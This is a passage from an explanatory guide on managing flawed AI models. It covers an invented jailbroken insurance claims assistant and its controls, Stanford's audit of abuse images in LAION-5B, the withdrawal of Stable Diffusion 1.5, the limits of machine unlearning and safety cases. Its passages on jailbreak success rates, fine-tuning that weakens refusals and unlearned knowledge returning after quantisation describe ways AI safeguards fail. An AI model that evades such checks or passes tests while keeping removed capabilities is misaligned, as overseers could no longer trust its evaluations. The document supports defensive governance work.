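Compensating controls tend to stay in place after the emergency that justified them. A written record of each control, with an end date and a named person, makes it harder to forget that the flaw is still there. The example record below is for the insurer in the invented incident, ten days after the developer's notice.

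| Entry | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Flaw and product | Jailbreak in Notice 1; claims assistant, with the fingerprint of the model file in use |
| Owner | Head of claims, with a named deputy. Either can switch the assistant off without asking anyone. |
| Controls | Payment approval disconnected since 3 June; filter on requests and answers since 10 June; accounts locked after three blocked requests; no outbound traffic except to the insurer's own mail server |
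| Residual risk | In 1,000 jailbreak attempts through the whole product, 40 produced a harmful answer. None could start a payment. The filter wrongly blocks about 100 of 20,000 honest requests a day. |
| Expiry date | 10 July. If nobody renews the decision by then, the assistant goes off. |
| Retest | Every Monday, and after any change to the model, the filter or the tools |
| Switch off if | Harmful answers exceed 80 in 1,000 in a retest; anyone obtains another customer's data; or the filter stops working |

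The owner should be the person whose department would suffer from a failure. The software firm that supplied the filter has a reason to judge it favorably, and the security team may not know how much the claims department needs the assistant.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. The record should give it as a measurement of the whole product, because multiplying the success rates of separate parts is valid only if the parts are independent. The figure of 40 in 1,000 came from a fixed set of prompts, so it reflects only attackers who don't adapt. Having a skilled tester spend a day trying to get past the controls would give the owner a better idea of the risk from attackers who do adapt.

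Outside events can make a result out of date before the next Monday test. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new misuse techniques and newly reported vulnerabilities. Any of these is a reason to retest at once. If a model came without a cryptographic signature, the two companies also advise recording its integrity as an open risk. The insurer's assistant runs on a quantised copy from a third party, so it may need that entry even after the jailbreak is fixed.

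The insurer should agree in advance on the conditions for switching off the service, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. It should write them as numbers or events that a junior employee could check at a weekend. It should also build the filter condition into the product, so that if the filter fails, requests stop instead of going through unchecked.

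## Withdrawn datasets and the models trained on them

Filters and access limits restrict what a flawed model can do, but they help little when the fault lies in its training data, which may include illegal images or photographs of people who never agreed to be in it. The owner has to clean or delete the data and also decide what to do about the model, because deleting the data doesn't change a model already trained on it.

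### How Stanford checked LAION-5B

LAION-5B, published by the German non-profit LAION, is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web. Each entry has a caption and some computed values, such as how likely the picture is to be explicit. The list contains no pictures, so anyone training a model on it first has to download them from the linked sites. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

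David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking the list in about September 2023. Somebody outside Stanford had reported problematic content and could not get anyone to act, he told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known child sexual abuse images. Thiel recalled a default limit of five queries a second, at which the whole list would have taken about 37 years, so he had to choose what to check:

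1. He picked entries that LAION's own values marked as likely to be explicit and sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched the pictures itself.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that could lawfully view the material and confirm or reject each one.
3. He looked for entries resembling the confirmed ones and sent hundreds of thousands of these to PhotoDNA.
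4. For pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
5. He compared exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December 2023. He had found 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008 (about 31%), according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

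About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so a model trained earlier may have learned from abuse images that nobody can now find. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

### The withdrawal and the complaint about notice

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before Thiel's report came out. LAION (2023) called the step temporary and, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, noted that EU law required the abuse material to be deleted immediately. It also urged everyone with a copy of the datasets to delete it or remove the suspect links.

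LAION (2024) complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. This departed from coordinated disclosure, and earlier notice would have given LAION time to prepare instructions for people with copies. But LAION had earlier warnings. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, and 404 Media found messages from 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that the dataset contained such images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that a LAION engineer wrote that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

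### Cleaning the dataset without publishing a map to it

The repositories that hold such datasets keep a public record of every change. Thiel realised that an update deleting only the few thousand illegal links would therefore publish a list of them.

LAION solved this by removing far more links than it had to. It started with the suspect links, which it found by comparing a fingerprint of each picture with lists from three partners. It didn't have to open the links because it had recorded the fingerprints in early 2023, to guard against attackers swapping the pictures.

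| Source of the list | Fingerprints supplied | Matching entries in LAION-5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three together | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, so some entries presumably matched more than one list. LAION says the 2,236 include all 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might expose private information about children.

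In August 2024 LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the original. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, including most of the explicit pictures. About one in 29,000 of the 65 million entries is a suspected link to abuse material.

Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can clean it by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and deleting every entry that is missing from the new list, along with any picture they downloaded from that entry. They don't need to know which of the deleted entries linked to illegal images.

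LAION's figure of 2,236 links limits only how many known images its method could have found. The method could miss a resized copy of a known picture, because resizing changes an exact fingerprint, and it would miss any picture that no child-protection group had catalogued by July 2024. LAION therefore goes too far when it treats 2,236 as an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the number refutes claims of many thousands. A team that cleaned its copy in 2024 should check it again when new lists appear.

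Old copies still had to be tracked down one by one. After the new release, Hugging Face employee yjernite wrote in *Legal issue(s)* to someone who had uploaded what seemed to be the original list, telling them that its content broke the site's rules and recommending that they update or remove it. LAION now asks people for contact details before they can download the cleaned version on Hugging Face, so it will know whom to write to if another problem turns up.

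### Stable Diffusion 1.5

According to Courthouse News, Thiel's report advised most holders of training sets derived from LAION-5B to delete or clean them. It also said that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Nine days after publication, Thiel told Hendrix that he knew of no one who had removed a model, although he thought most of the harm came from the models.

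Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway, the New York company whose page hosted it, removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The explanation did not mention the training data, so owners of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had no reason to think the removal concerned them.

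Copies uploaded by others remained available. Comfy-Org describes its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as an "archival re-upload" that is byte-for-byte identical to Runway's file and useful for testing old models. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* identifies another copy as a mirror of the deprecated model. Hugging Face counted 9,410 downloads in one month for a third copy, which had an empty model card.

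Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of derivatives, many of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn wrote that models based on 1.5 were still the most popular way to make synthetic abuse images in offenders' online communities. Runway's removal of 1.5 had no direct effect on these derivatives.

Hosted copies were easier to retire. DeepInfra, which runs models for customers, replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5, citing low usage, and now redirects requests to a newer image model, according to DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*. A hosting firm withdrawing a model because of its training data could do the same in an afternoon, though it should tell customers why their images have changed.

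### Datasets that people kept using

LAION's withdrawal went better than most earlier ones. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, examined six well-known cases, including partial removals. Only the creators of Tiny Images told people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Three of the six disappeared from their websites without explanation.

One of the three was MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs that Microsoft deleted in 2019 after critics showed that it included private individuals who had not consented. Microsoft told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over". Another was DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus. It had broken the university's rules on research with human subjects, and its lead author apologised in the student newspaper, where few foreign users of the data would have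 read it.

For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. In that sample, papers published in 2020, the year after both withdrawals, used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. If the sample was representative, the full totals were about 365 and 270. Their earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, had already counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal.

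Most of this use was through derivatives. Five datasets still contained original MS-Celeb-1M pictures, and 20 GitHub repositories still offered models trained on the dataset. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 such repositories that Peng and colleagues originally found had licences that allowed commercial use. A company could therefore download a face recognition model whose licence appeared to allow commercial use and never learn what data its developer had trained it on.

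Use may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. But the search relied on the dataset's name, so it would have missed any project that used a model trained on the dataset without naming it.

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found a similar problem in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the centre reported nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors, more than 120 of them showing identified victims. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents had offered the data since June 2019, and removed the images after the centre sent a notice.

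More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. The centre reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 used the dataset and 29 relied on the classifier. Cleaning the dataset would not change the classifier, which most of the reviewed projects relied on.

### What deleting the data does to the model

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the effect of one example gets mixed with the effects of all the later ones.

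A developer cannot remove a picture's effect from a trained model by subtracting the change it made during training, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway towards the value of the next example. An example with value 8 moves it to 4, and one with value 10 then moves it to 7. Without the first example, the weight would have ended at 5. The first example's step added 4, but subtracting 4 from 7 gives 3, not 5. The developer can get the right answer by going back to the point before the first example and training again without it.

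Deleting a withdrawn dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Deletion does stop the developer from training more models on the data and from possessing any illegal images in the dataset. It may also make the model harder to study, since nobody can later check what it was trained on.

A few training pictures can be recovered from a model's weights. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues searched among the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and got the model to generate near-copies of about 100. This makes repeated abuse images especially worrying. Thiel warned in his report, as quoted by 404 Media, that identical repeats reinforce the images of specific victims.

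The report was more cautious about how much the abuse images affected the model's general abilities. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children, and it can combine the two. The report said the abuse images probably had some influence but did not necessarily change the output drastically beyond what this ability already allowed. Retraining on the same data without the 2,236 links might therefore produce a model that could do much the same harm, so Thiel recommended keeping explicit material and pictures of children out of the same training set.

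### Retraining and unlearning

Retraining from scratch on clean data is the only method that reliably removes what a model learned from the bad data. Training the original Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, according to its model card. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $300,000, not counting staff and failed attempts. A large language model can cost hundreds of times as much. Owners of derivatives would then face the difficulties of repeating their fine-tuning on the new base.

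*Machine unlearning* tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One exact version requires the developer to prepare by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining their answers. If bad data turns up in one part, only the model trained on that part needs retraining.

The method works well when one person asks for their data to be deleted, but badly for a contaminated web collection. If a developer had split LAION-5B at random into 1,000 parts, the 2,236 suspect entries would have landed in about 890 of them, and the small models trained on those parts would all need retraining.

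Approximate methods instead adjust the finished weights, usually by training the model to do badly on the unwanted data while keeping its other skills. They need much less computation, but tests show that the knowledge is often still there. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that language models put through unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities retained, on average, 21% of what they were supposed to have forgotten at full precision, and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them erased much of the change. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the full-precision model had passed its test, while users of a quantised copy got most of the removed knowledge back.

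Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used unlearning methods to suppress a set of facts in models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. Accuracy on the other facts recovered to 88% of its original level, although the retraining data gave no clues to them. For image models, Pham and colleagues (2023) recovered supposedly erased concepts after every erasure method they tested, without altering the weights. These studies predate 2025, so newer methods may do better, but anyone who claims that should test quantised and fine-tuned copies of the unlearned model as well as the model itself.

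Most unlearning methods need examples of what the model should forget, but a developer can't lawfully keep a set of abuse images for this purpose. The developer can try to suppress the general concept instead, but that is a different task, and traces of a particular picture may remain in the model.

Keeping data out before training works better than trying to remove its influence afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of language models. The resulting models resisted learning this material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. This result does not show how to repair a model already trained on the data, but it supports retraining without it.

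### Orders to delete models

Regulators can force a company to delete a model it built from wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, because the company has to give up the product as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission has obtained such orders in several settlements.

| Company and year | What the Commission alleged | What the company had to delete |
| --- | --- | --- |
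| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept pictures from closed accounts | Those pictures, and face recognition models developed with users' pictures |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its Kurbo app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The data, and any algorithms derived from it |
| Ring, 2023 | Staff could view customers' private videos, and the company used some to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
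| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its stores used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them, with instructions to third parties to do the same |

The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that authorities in the EU could, where proportionate, order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data.

These orders work because the company holds the model or knows who does. Rite Aid had to pass the instruction on, which comes closest to the recall a flawed base model needs. None of the four orders concerned weights that strangers had already downloaded. A similar order to Runway over Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have left mirrored copies online.

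### Whether tainted data is reason enough

Thiel wanted all the unprotected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 gone and called it a "toxic base-level model". He told Hendrix of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make explicit images of schoolchildren. But this argument is about what the models do, so it would apply equally to a model with the same abilities trained only on legal data.

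Some researchers object to withdrawing even seriously flawed datasets. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that criticised LAION's previous dataset, LAION-400M, argued that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little to fix the underlying problem. Peng and colleagues also note that deletion conflicts with keeping a record, since people need to study data that shaped systems in everyday use. Thiel himself said that some researchers still need to work on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A restricted archive would give them access without keeping downloads open to everyone.

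Another objection is that withdrawal penalises openness. Stanford could inspect LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and Thiel suspects that models trained on secret data have the same problem to varying degrees. If publishing a dataset can lead to its withdrawal while competitors' secret datasets go uninspected, developers will publish less about their data. It is better to require inspection of closed datasets too, as Thiel suggests, than to excuse the open ones.

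NudeNet is a harder case than Stable Diffusion because its classifier recognises nudity rather than generating it, and people use it to keep explicit pictures out of products. The Canadian centre recommended better checks on datasets and research proposals but did not ask anyone to withdraw the classifier. A rule that every model trained on any tainted data must be withdrawn would remove a safety tool, possibly before a replacement was ready.

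The reason for withdrawing the data should decide what happens to the model. If the worry is what the model might do or reproduce, its owner can test for that, and should stop distributing the model if it fails or nobody can test it safely. If the wrong is profiting from people's data without permission, as the Commission alleged against Everalbum, the owner should retrain or delete the model even if it passes such tests. On this approach, Stable Diffusion 1.5 should have been taken down in December 2023 because of what it could do, even if the dataset had never contained the 2,236 links. The NudeNet classifier could stay in service while somebody trains a replacement on checked data, provided it can't reproduce its training images. A victim might reasonably object even to that temporary use, and testing can't settle whether it is acceptable.

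### If a withdrawn dataset turns up in a model's history

A team that finds the name of a withdrawn dataset in a training log, an old paper or a supplier's documentation can work through these steps.

1. Establish which version of the dataset the developer used, and when. A cleaned release may have the same name as the original or a similar one.
2. Find out why its creators withdrew it. Look beyond their own notice, since Microsoft's and Runway's stated reasons did not mention the criticism.
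3. If the data may include abuse images, stop all access to it, and do not search for or open the images. Get legal advice the same day on reporting and on whether to preserve anything before deletion, and contact a child-protection hotline.
4. Locate every copy of the data, including backups, downloaded pictures, subsets and datasets that colleagues built from it.
5. Clean the copies with a published comparison list if one exists, or delete them. Record the date of the list and check again when a newer one appears.
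6. List every model trained on the data, including sibling models, filters and ready-made components such as image encoders. A missing lineage record does not clear a model.
7. Decide for each model whether the problem is its behaviour, the origin of its data or both. Test for the first, but do not accept a clean test as an answer to the second.
8. Stop new downloads of any model that fails. Choose between retraining, replacing it and deleting it, and name a date and a person responsible.
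9. If the team tries unlearning, test the result after quantisation and after a short fine-tune, and describe it to users as a reduction in risk.
10. Tell the owners of derivatives which dataset was involved, why its creators withdrew it and whether to delete their copies. Leave that notice on the model's page after the files have gone.

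## Judging whether the response has worked

A team can finish every step of a response without knowing how much of the flaw remains. A deployer can close its own incident once its product passes the test, even if other copies are still flawed. The developer of the base model also has to account for copies that belong to other people, and an auditor has to decide whether either of them closed the incident on good evidence. Teams should write down the conditions for closing before the results arrive, because after weeks of work on a repair they will be tempted to accept whatever figure they reach.

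### Five measures

In the table, a *known derivative* is one that the developer has found in records or by testing.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Hosted model | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share warned | Owners who got the warning, divided by known derivatives | Measurable, because the operator has a list of accounts | Only for derivatives that somebody has found |
| Share repaired or withdrawn | Derivatives that pass the test or are no longer on offer, divided by known derivatives | Measurable, as the share of requests that a repaired version answers | Measurable for public copies; private owners have to report |
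| Time to each | Days until half of the known derivatives have reached that stage | In the operator's logs | Partly, from messages and changes to public files |
| Share of current downloads still flawed | Last month's downloads of files that fail the test, divided by all downloads of the family | Does not apply; count requests to flawed versions | Only on platforms that publish download counts |
| Retest result | Share of test requests that still get a harmful answer | One test for each version in service | One test for each copy |

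The time measures record when half the owners have acted, because an average could not be calculated until all of them had, and some never will. A warning to an abandoned account counts as sent even though nobody has read it, so the developer should report acknowledgements separately.

The share of downloads that are still of the flawed version shows whether new users are picking up the flaw. This can go on for a long time. In 2025, 13% of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions. This share doesn't count the copies people already run, and for open weights no other measure does either. A hosted model's operator sees only its own servers, so if another cloud firm also serves the model, the operator needs that firm's logs before it can close the incident.

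All the shares depend on which models count as derivatives. When Han and Takahashi chose models for their patch experiments, four small base models had about 2,700 tagged derivatives in total, and a keyword filter cut the list to about 1,300. The filter suited their purpose because they wanted well-documented models. A developer that reported completion on such a shortlist would leave out about half the derivatives, and the owners who remained would probably be the easiest to reach.

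### Completion rates in product recalls

Car makers in the United States must report how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains how it calculates completion rates in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). It divides the number of vehicles repaired, or inspected and found sound, by the number recalled minus those that are beyond reach, for example because they have been exported, stolen or scrapped. It compares recalls at the fifth quarterly report after the repair becomes available, so that older recalls don't look better just because makers have had more time to repair the vehicles.

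Owners brought in 61% of the vehicles that major makers recalled between 2010 and 2022. NHTSA can't verify the makers' figures. NHTSA's later report, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), gives 65.8% for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022.

The completion rate falls sharply with vehicle age. For recalls issued in 2022, the rate was 84.9% when the oldest vehicle was a 2023 model, 54.3% when it was a 2016 model and 27.3% when it was a 2010 model. NHTSA's summary by age group probably has two rows swapped. It gives 34.2% for recalls whose oldest vehicle was four to nine years old and 62.6% for ten years or more, but its detailed figures show completion falling with age. With the rows corrected, completion falls from 84.1% for vehicles up to three years old to 62.6% and then 34.2%. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry body, reports a similar decline,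 from 83% for newer vehicles to 44% at five to ten years.

Owners of recalled cars become harder to reach as the cars age, because the cars are sold and owners stop visiting the dealers who have their addresses. NHTSA reports that up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address each year. One maker found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its letters. Firms that build on a base model probably also become harder to reach over time, because a firm that downloaded the model two years ago has little reason to look at its page again.

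Delay also lowers completion rates. Recalls reached roughly 80% completion when the maker could offer the repair within 60 days, but only about 50% when owners had to wait a year. The difference may partly reflect which defects take longest to fix.

Who sends a warning also matters. Letters from state motor vehicle departments, which owners know and trust, produced two to three times as many repairs as makers' letters alone. Similarly, owners of a derivative model might respond better to a notice from the platform that hosts it than to one from a developer they have never dealt with. Compulsion works best. Australia refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, which can explode, and its repair campaign reached 99.9% completion. A model platform could block downloads of a flawed file, but people who already have a copy could keep running it, because models don't need annual registration.

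Figures for AI-enabled medical devices cover how often recalls happen, not how many devices makers repaired. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 devices that the Food and Drug Administration authorised by November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of them accounted for 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, according to Optometry Times (2025). A repaired model is in effect a new release, so its owner should test it most often in the first year.

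A device recall also has a formal end, which comes when the agency judges that the firm has made all reasonable efforts and can reasonably assume it has removed or corrected the product as thoroughly as the hazard requires. This standard is more realistic for open weights than waiting until no flawed copy exists.

### The invented incident at its close

The invented base model has 5,000 derivatives, and 3,750 of them (75%) are open to the jailbreak. The developer knows of 4,800 derivatives, of which 3,000 were declared and 1,800 were found by the provenance test. It can reach the owners of 2,880 of these (60%), and half of those owners act, so 1,440 models are repaired. If owners of sound and flawed models are equally likely to act, about 1,080 of the repaired models had the flaw, which is 29% of all the flawed models. The other 2,670 flawed models are unchanged.

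| Change to one assumption | Flawed models repaired | Share of the 3,750 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,080 | 29% |
| The developer finds all 5,000 | 1,125 | 30% |
| It reaches every owner it has found | 1,800 | 48% |
| Every owner it reaches acts | 2,160 | 58% |
| The repair works only four times in five | 864 | 23% |

Raising the share of owners who act would add the most repairs, because it is the lowest of the three rates and so has the most room to rise. Finding the last 200 derivatives would add only 45 repairs. The earlier search was still worthwhile, since without the 1,800 undeclared models there would have been only 675 repairs in total. The developer should now spend its time making the repair easier to install and asking platforms to pass on the notice.

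Owners who run the test before acting will do better than the table's figures. If all 1,440 repairs went to flawed models, the share would be 38%. If owners of sound models were the most likely to act, it could be as low as 19%. Changing the 75% figure would change the number of models left to repair but not the percentage, as long as the figure is the same in every group.

The choice of denominator can make the same response look much better. A developer that left every owner it couldn't reach out of the total, as though their models were no longer in use, like scrapped cars, would report 1,440 out of 2,880, or 50%. But those models still work, and many still have users.

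Counting models also gives a student's abandoned upload the same weight as a popular quantised copy. Suppose the 100 most popular flawed derivatives received 80% of all downloads of flawed derivatives before the notice, and the developer has since helped the owners of 90 of them install the repair. If the remaining downloads are spread evenly over the other models, about 23% of current downloads are still flawed, although 71% of the models are. If the developer had set a limit of 15% of downloads for closing the incident, it has missed that limit, but repairing the last ten popular derivatives would bring the share just below it.

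After that, the developer can end the emergency work, but it should not describe the flaw as fixed. It should publish the number of models still unrepaired, leave the notice up and test a random sample of the models that owners report as repaired. American car makers report on each recall for eight quarters and then once a year for three years, and the developer could follow the same timetable. It should reopen the incident if there are signs of attacks or if a new version of the jailbreak defeats the repair.

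### Reopening the safety case

The software firm in the invented incident has one product to judge, the claims assistant, and wrote a safety case for it before launch. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers one system in a given context. The base model's tests can therefore support the firm's case but can't replace it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The firm might have claimed that its assistant refuses harmful requests. Its evidence was the developer's tests of the base model, and its argument was that light fine-tuning would not change the result. The jailbreak invalidates the evidence. The argument was already weak, because fine-tuning can make models easier to attack. *NeST*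 (2026) reports that the average success rate of attacks on ten models rose from 44.5% to 53.8% after downstream fine-tuning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card stating that its results apply only to the tested release, and that a merged, distilled or fine-tuned model needs new tests.

Engineers call anything that undermines a safety claim a *defeater*. For *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that teams document defeaters inconsistently, so they designed a standard card for recording them. The firm's card for the jailbreak would list the source (Notice 1), the model version, the claims affected, the mitigation and its limits, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt another review.

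To find the affected claims, the firm needs a record of what each piece of evidence depends on. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that lists these dependencies and marks each as critical, relevant or peripheral. After a major change to a component, his default rules have the following effects:

- Evidence that depends critically on the component becomes invalid, and the claim it supported goes back to "Unresolved".
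- Evidence for which the component is relevant needs a retest. Until a stated deadline it can support the existing use of the system, but not an expansion.
- Evidence with only a peripheral dependency needs a person to confirm that it still holds.

A newly found jailbreak changes no file, so a firm that watches only for changes would miss it. The register lets the firm name other events that invalidate evidence, and a notice of a flaw in the base model should be one of them. Applied to the claims assistant, the marking might look like this:

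| Claim | Evidence before the notice | Status now | What would restore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model refuses harmful requests | The developer's tests of version 1.1 | Invalid | The notice's test, run on the repaired file that the product loads |
| Customers don't get harmful answers | The claim above, plus a few product tests | Unresolved | Tests of the whole product with its filter, including a day with a skilled tester |
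| The assistant approves only valid claims | A trial on past claims | Refuted on 3 June | Nothing. The firm replaces it with "the assistant can't approve payments" and tests the payment program. |
| The assistant can open only the file for the claim in hand | Tests of the program that controls access | Under review | A named person confirms that the program doesn't rely on the model |
| Answers about policy terms are accurate | Tests of the current model | Holds until the model changes | The same tests after the repair |

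The last row is easy to overlook. Retraining can also change ordinary answers, so a claim that the flaw didn't affect has to be checked again after the repair. The same is true of an update to a hosted model, which Lee and colleagues point out may happen outside the system owner's control.

Firms don't have to rebuild the whole assurance case each time. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), on automated driving, describes software that reruns the directly affected parts first and may skip the parts that depend on them if the results are the same. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method that marks reopened goals as awaiting evidence, then updates the mark and the version number when a new result arrives. Firms should keep the old versions as a record of what they believed on each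 date.

### How much new evidence is enough

Srivastava gives the example of an invented agent that handles refunds. In 25 forced attempts, no refund above the limit went through. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13.7%, above the 10% maximum he had set for a small trial, so the claim that the agent keeps to the limit stayed unresolved. After the team added a separate check on refunds, a reviewer from outside the team ran 60 attempts without a failure, which lowered the upper bound to 6.0%. (The rule of three gives 5%, but Srivastava uses a stricter interval.) Even then, his rules allowed only a 30-day trial on 5% of customer requests, since nobody had yet shown that unauthorised refunds never happen in real use. He calls the framework a proposal that nobody has validated, but he is right to treat a short run of clean results as weak evidence.

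Retest results also vary for reasons unrelated to the repair. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. An owner who repeats fine-tuning on the repaired base should therefore test models from more than one run before attributing a small improvement to the repair.

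Some researchers propose *dynamic safety cases*, which link claims to live measurements so that the case stays up to date. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, already requires such measurements. It adds monitors to check that the measurements themselves are working. Gohar and colleagues object that continuous monitoring responds only to triggers specified in advance. A claims assistant could show normal readings for months after a jailbreak for its base model is published, because nobody has attacked the product yet. Live measurements help detect attacks, but the firm still has to read its suppliers' notices.

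### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor who reviews the closed incident should ask the developer or firm for:

- the conditions for closing, with the date on which somebody wrote them down
- the denominator behind every percentage, with each excluded group and the reason for leaving it out
- the fingerprint of the tested file and of the file in service, which should match
- every claim that relied on the base model's tests, including those the team judged unaffected, and its reasons
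- the full retest results, with settings, repeated runs and failures
- the names of the testers, and whether any of them built the repair
- the remaining risk, the date on which the evidence expires and the events that would reopen the case

The auditor can also test the process by sending the firm a practice notice about a flaw in its base model, then checking which claims the firm marks and how long it takes.
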